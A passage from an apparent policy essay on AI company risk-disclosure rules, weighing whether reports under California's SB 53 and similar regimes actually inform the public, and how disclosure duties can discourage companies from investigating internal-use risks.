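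The hardest objection to answer is that disclosure may reassure people without informing them. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes an analyst who read OpenAI's published biological-risk tests for o1-preview and still couldn't tell whether the model met the company's definition of high risk. Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders may be unable to verify a report, but think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later be used against them. That seems too optimistic, since METR needed Anthropic's internal data to establish that the company's August report had understated its acceleration. SB 53 also excuses false statements that companies made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

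Disclosure rules can give companies a reason not to investigate. California requires companies to summarize any assessments they make of the risks from internal use, so a company that makes fewer assessments has less to report. The Commission has tried to make companies less afraid to report by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A regulator could go further and fine companies much more heavily for failing to investigate than for any problems they find.
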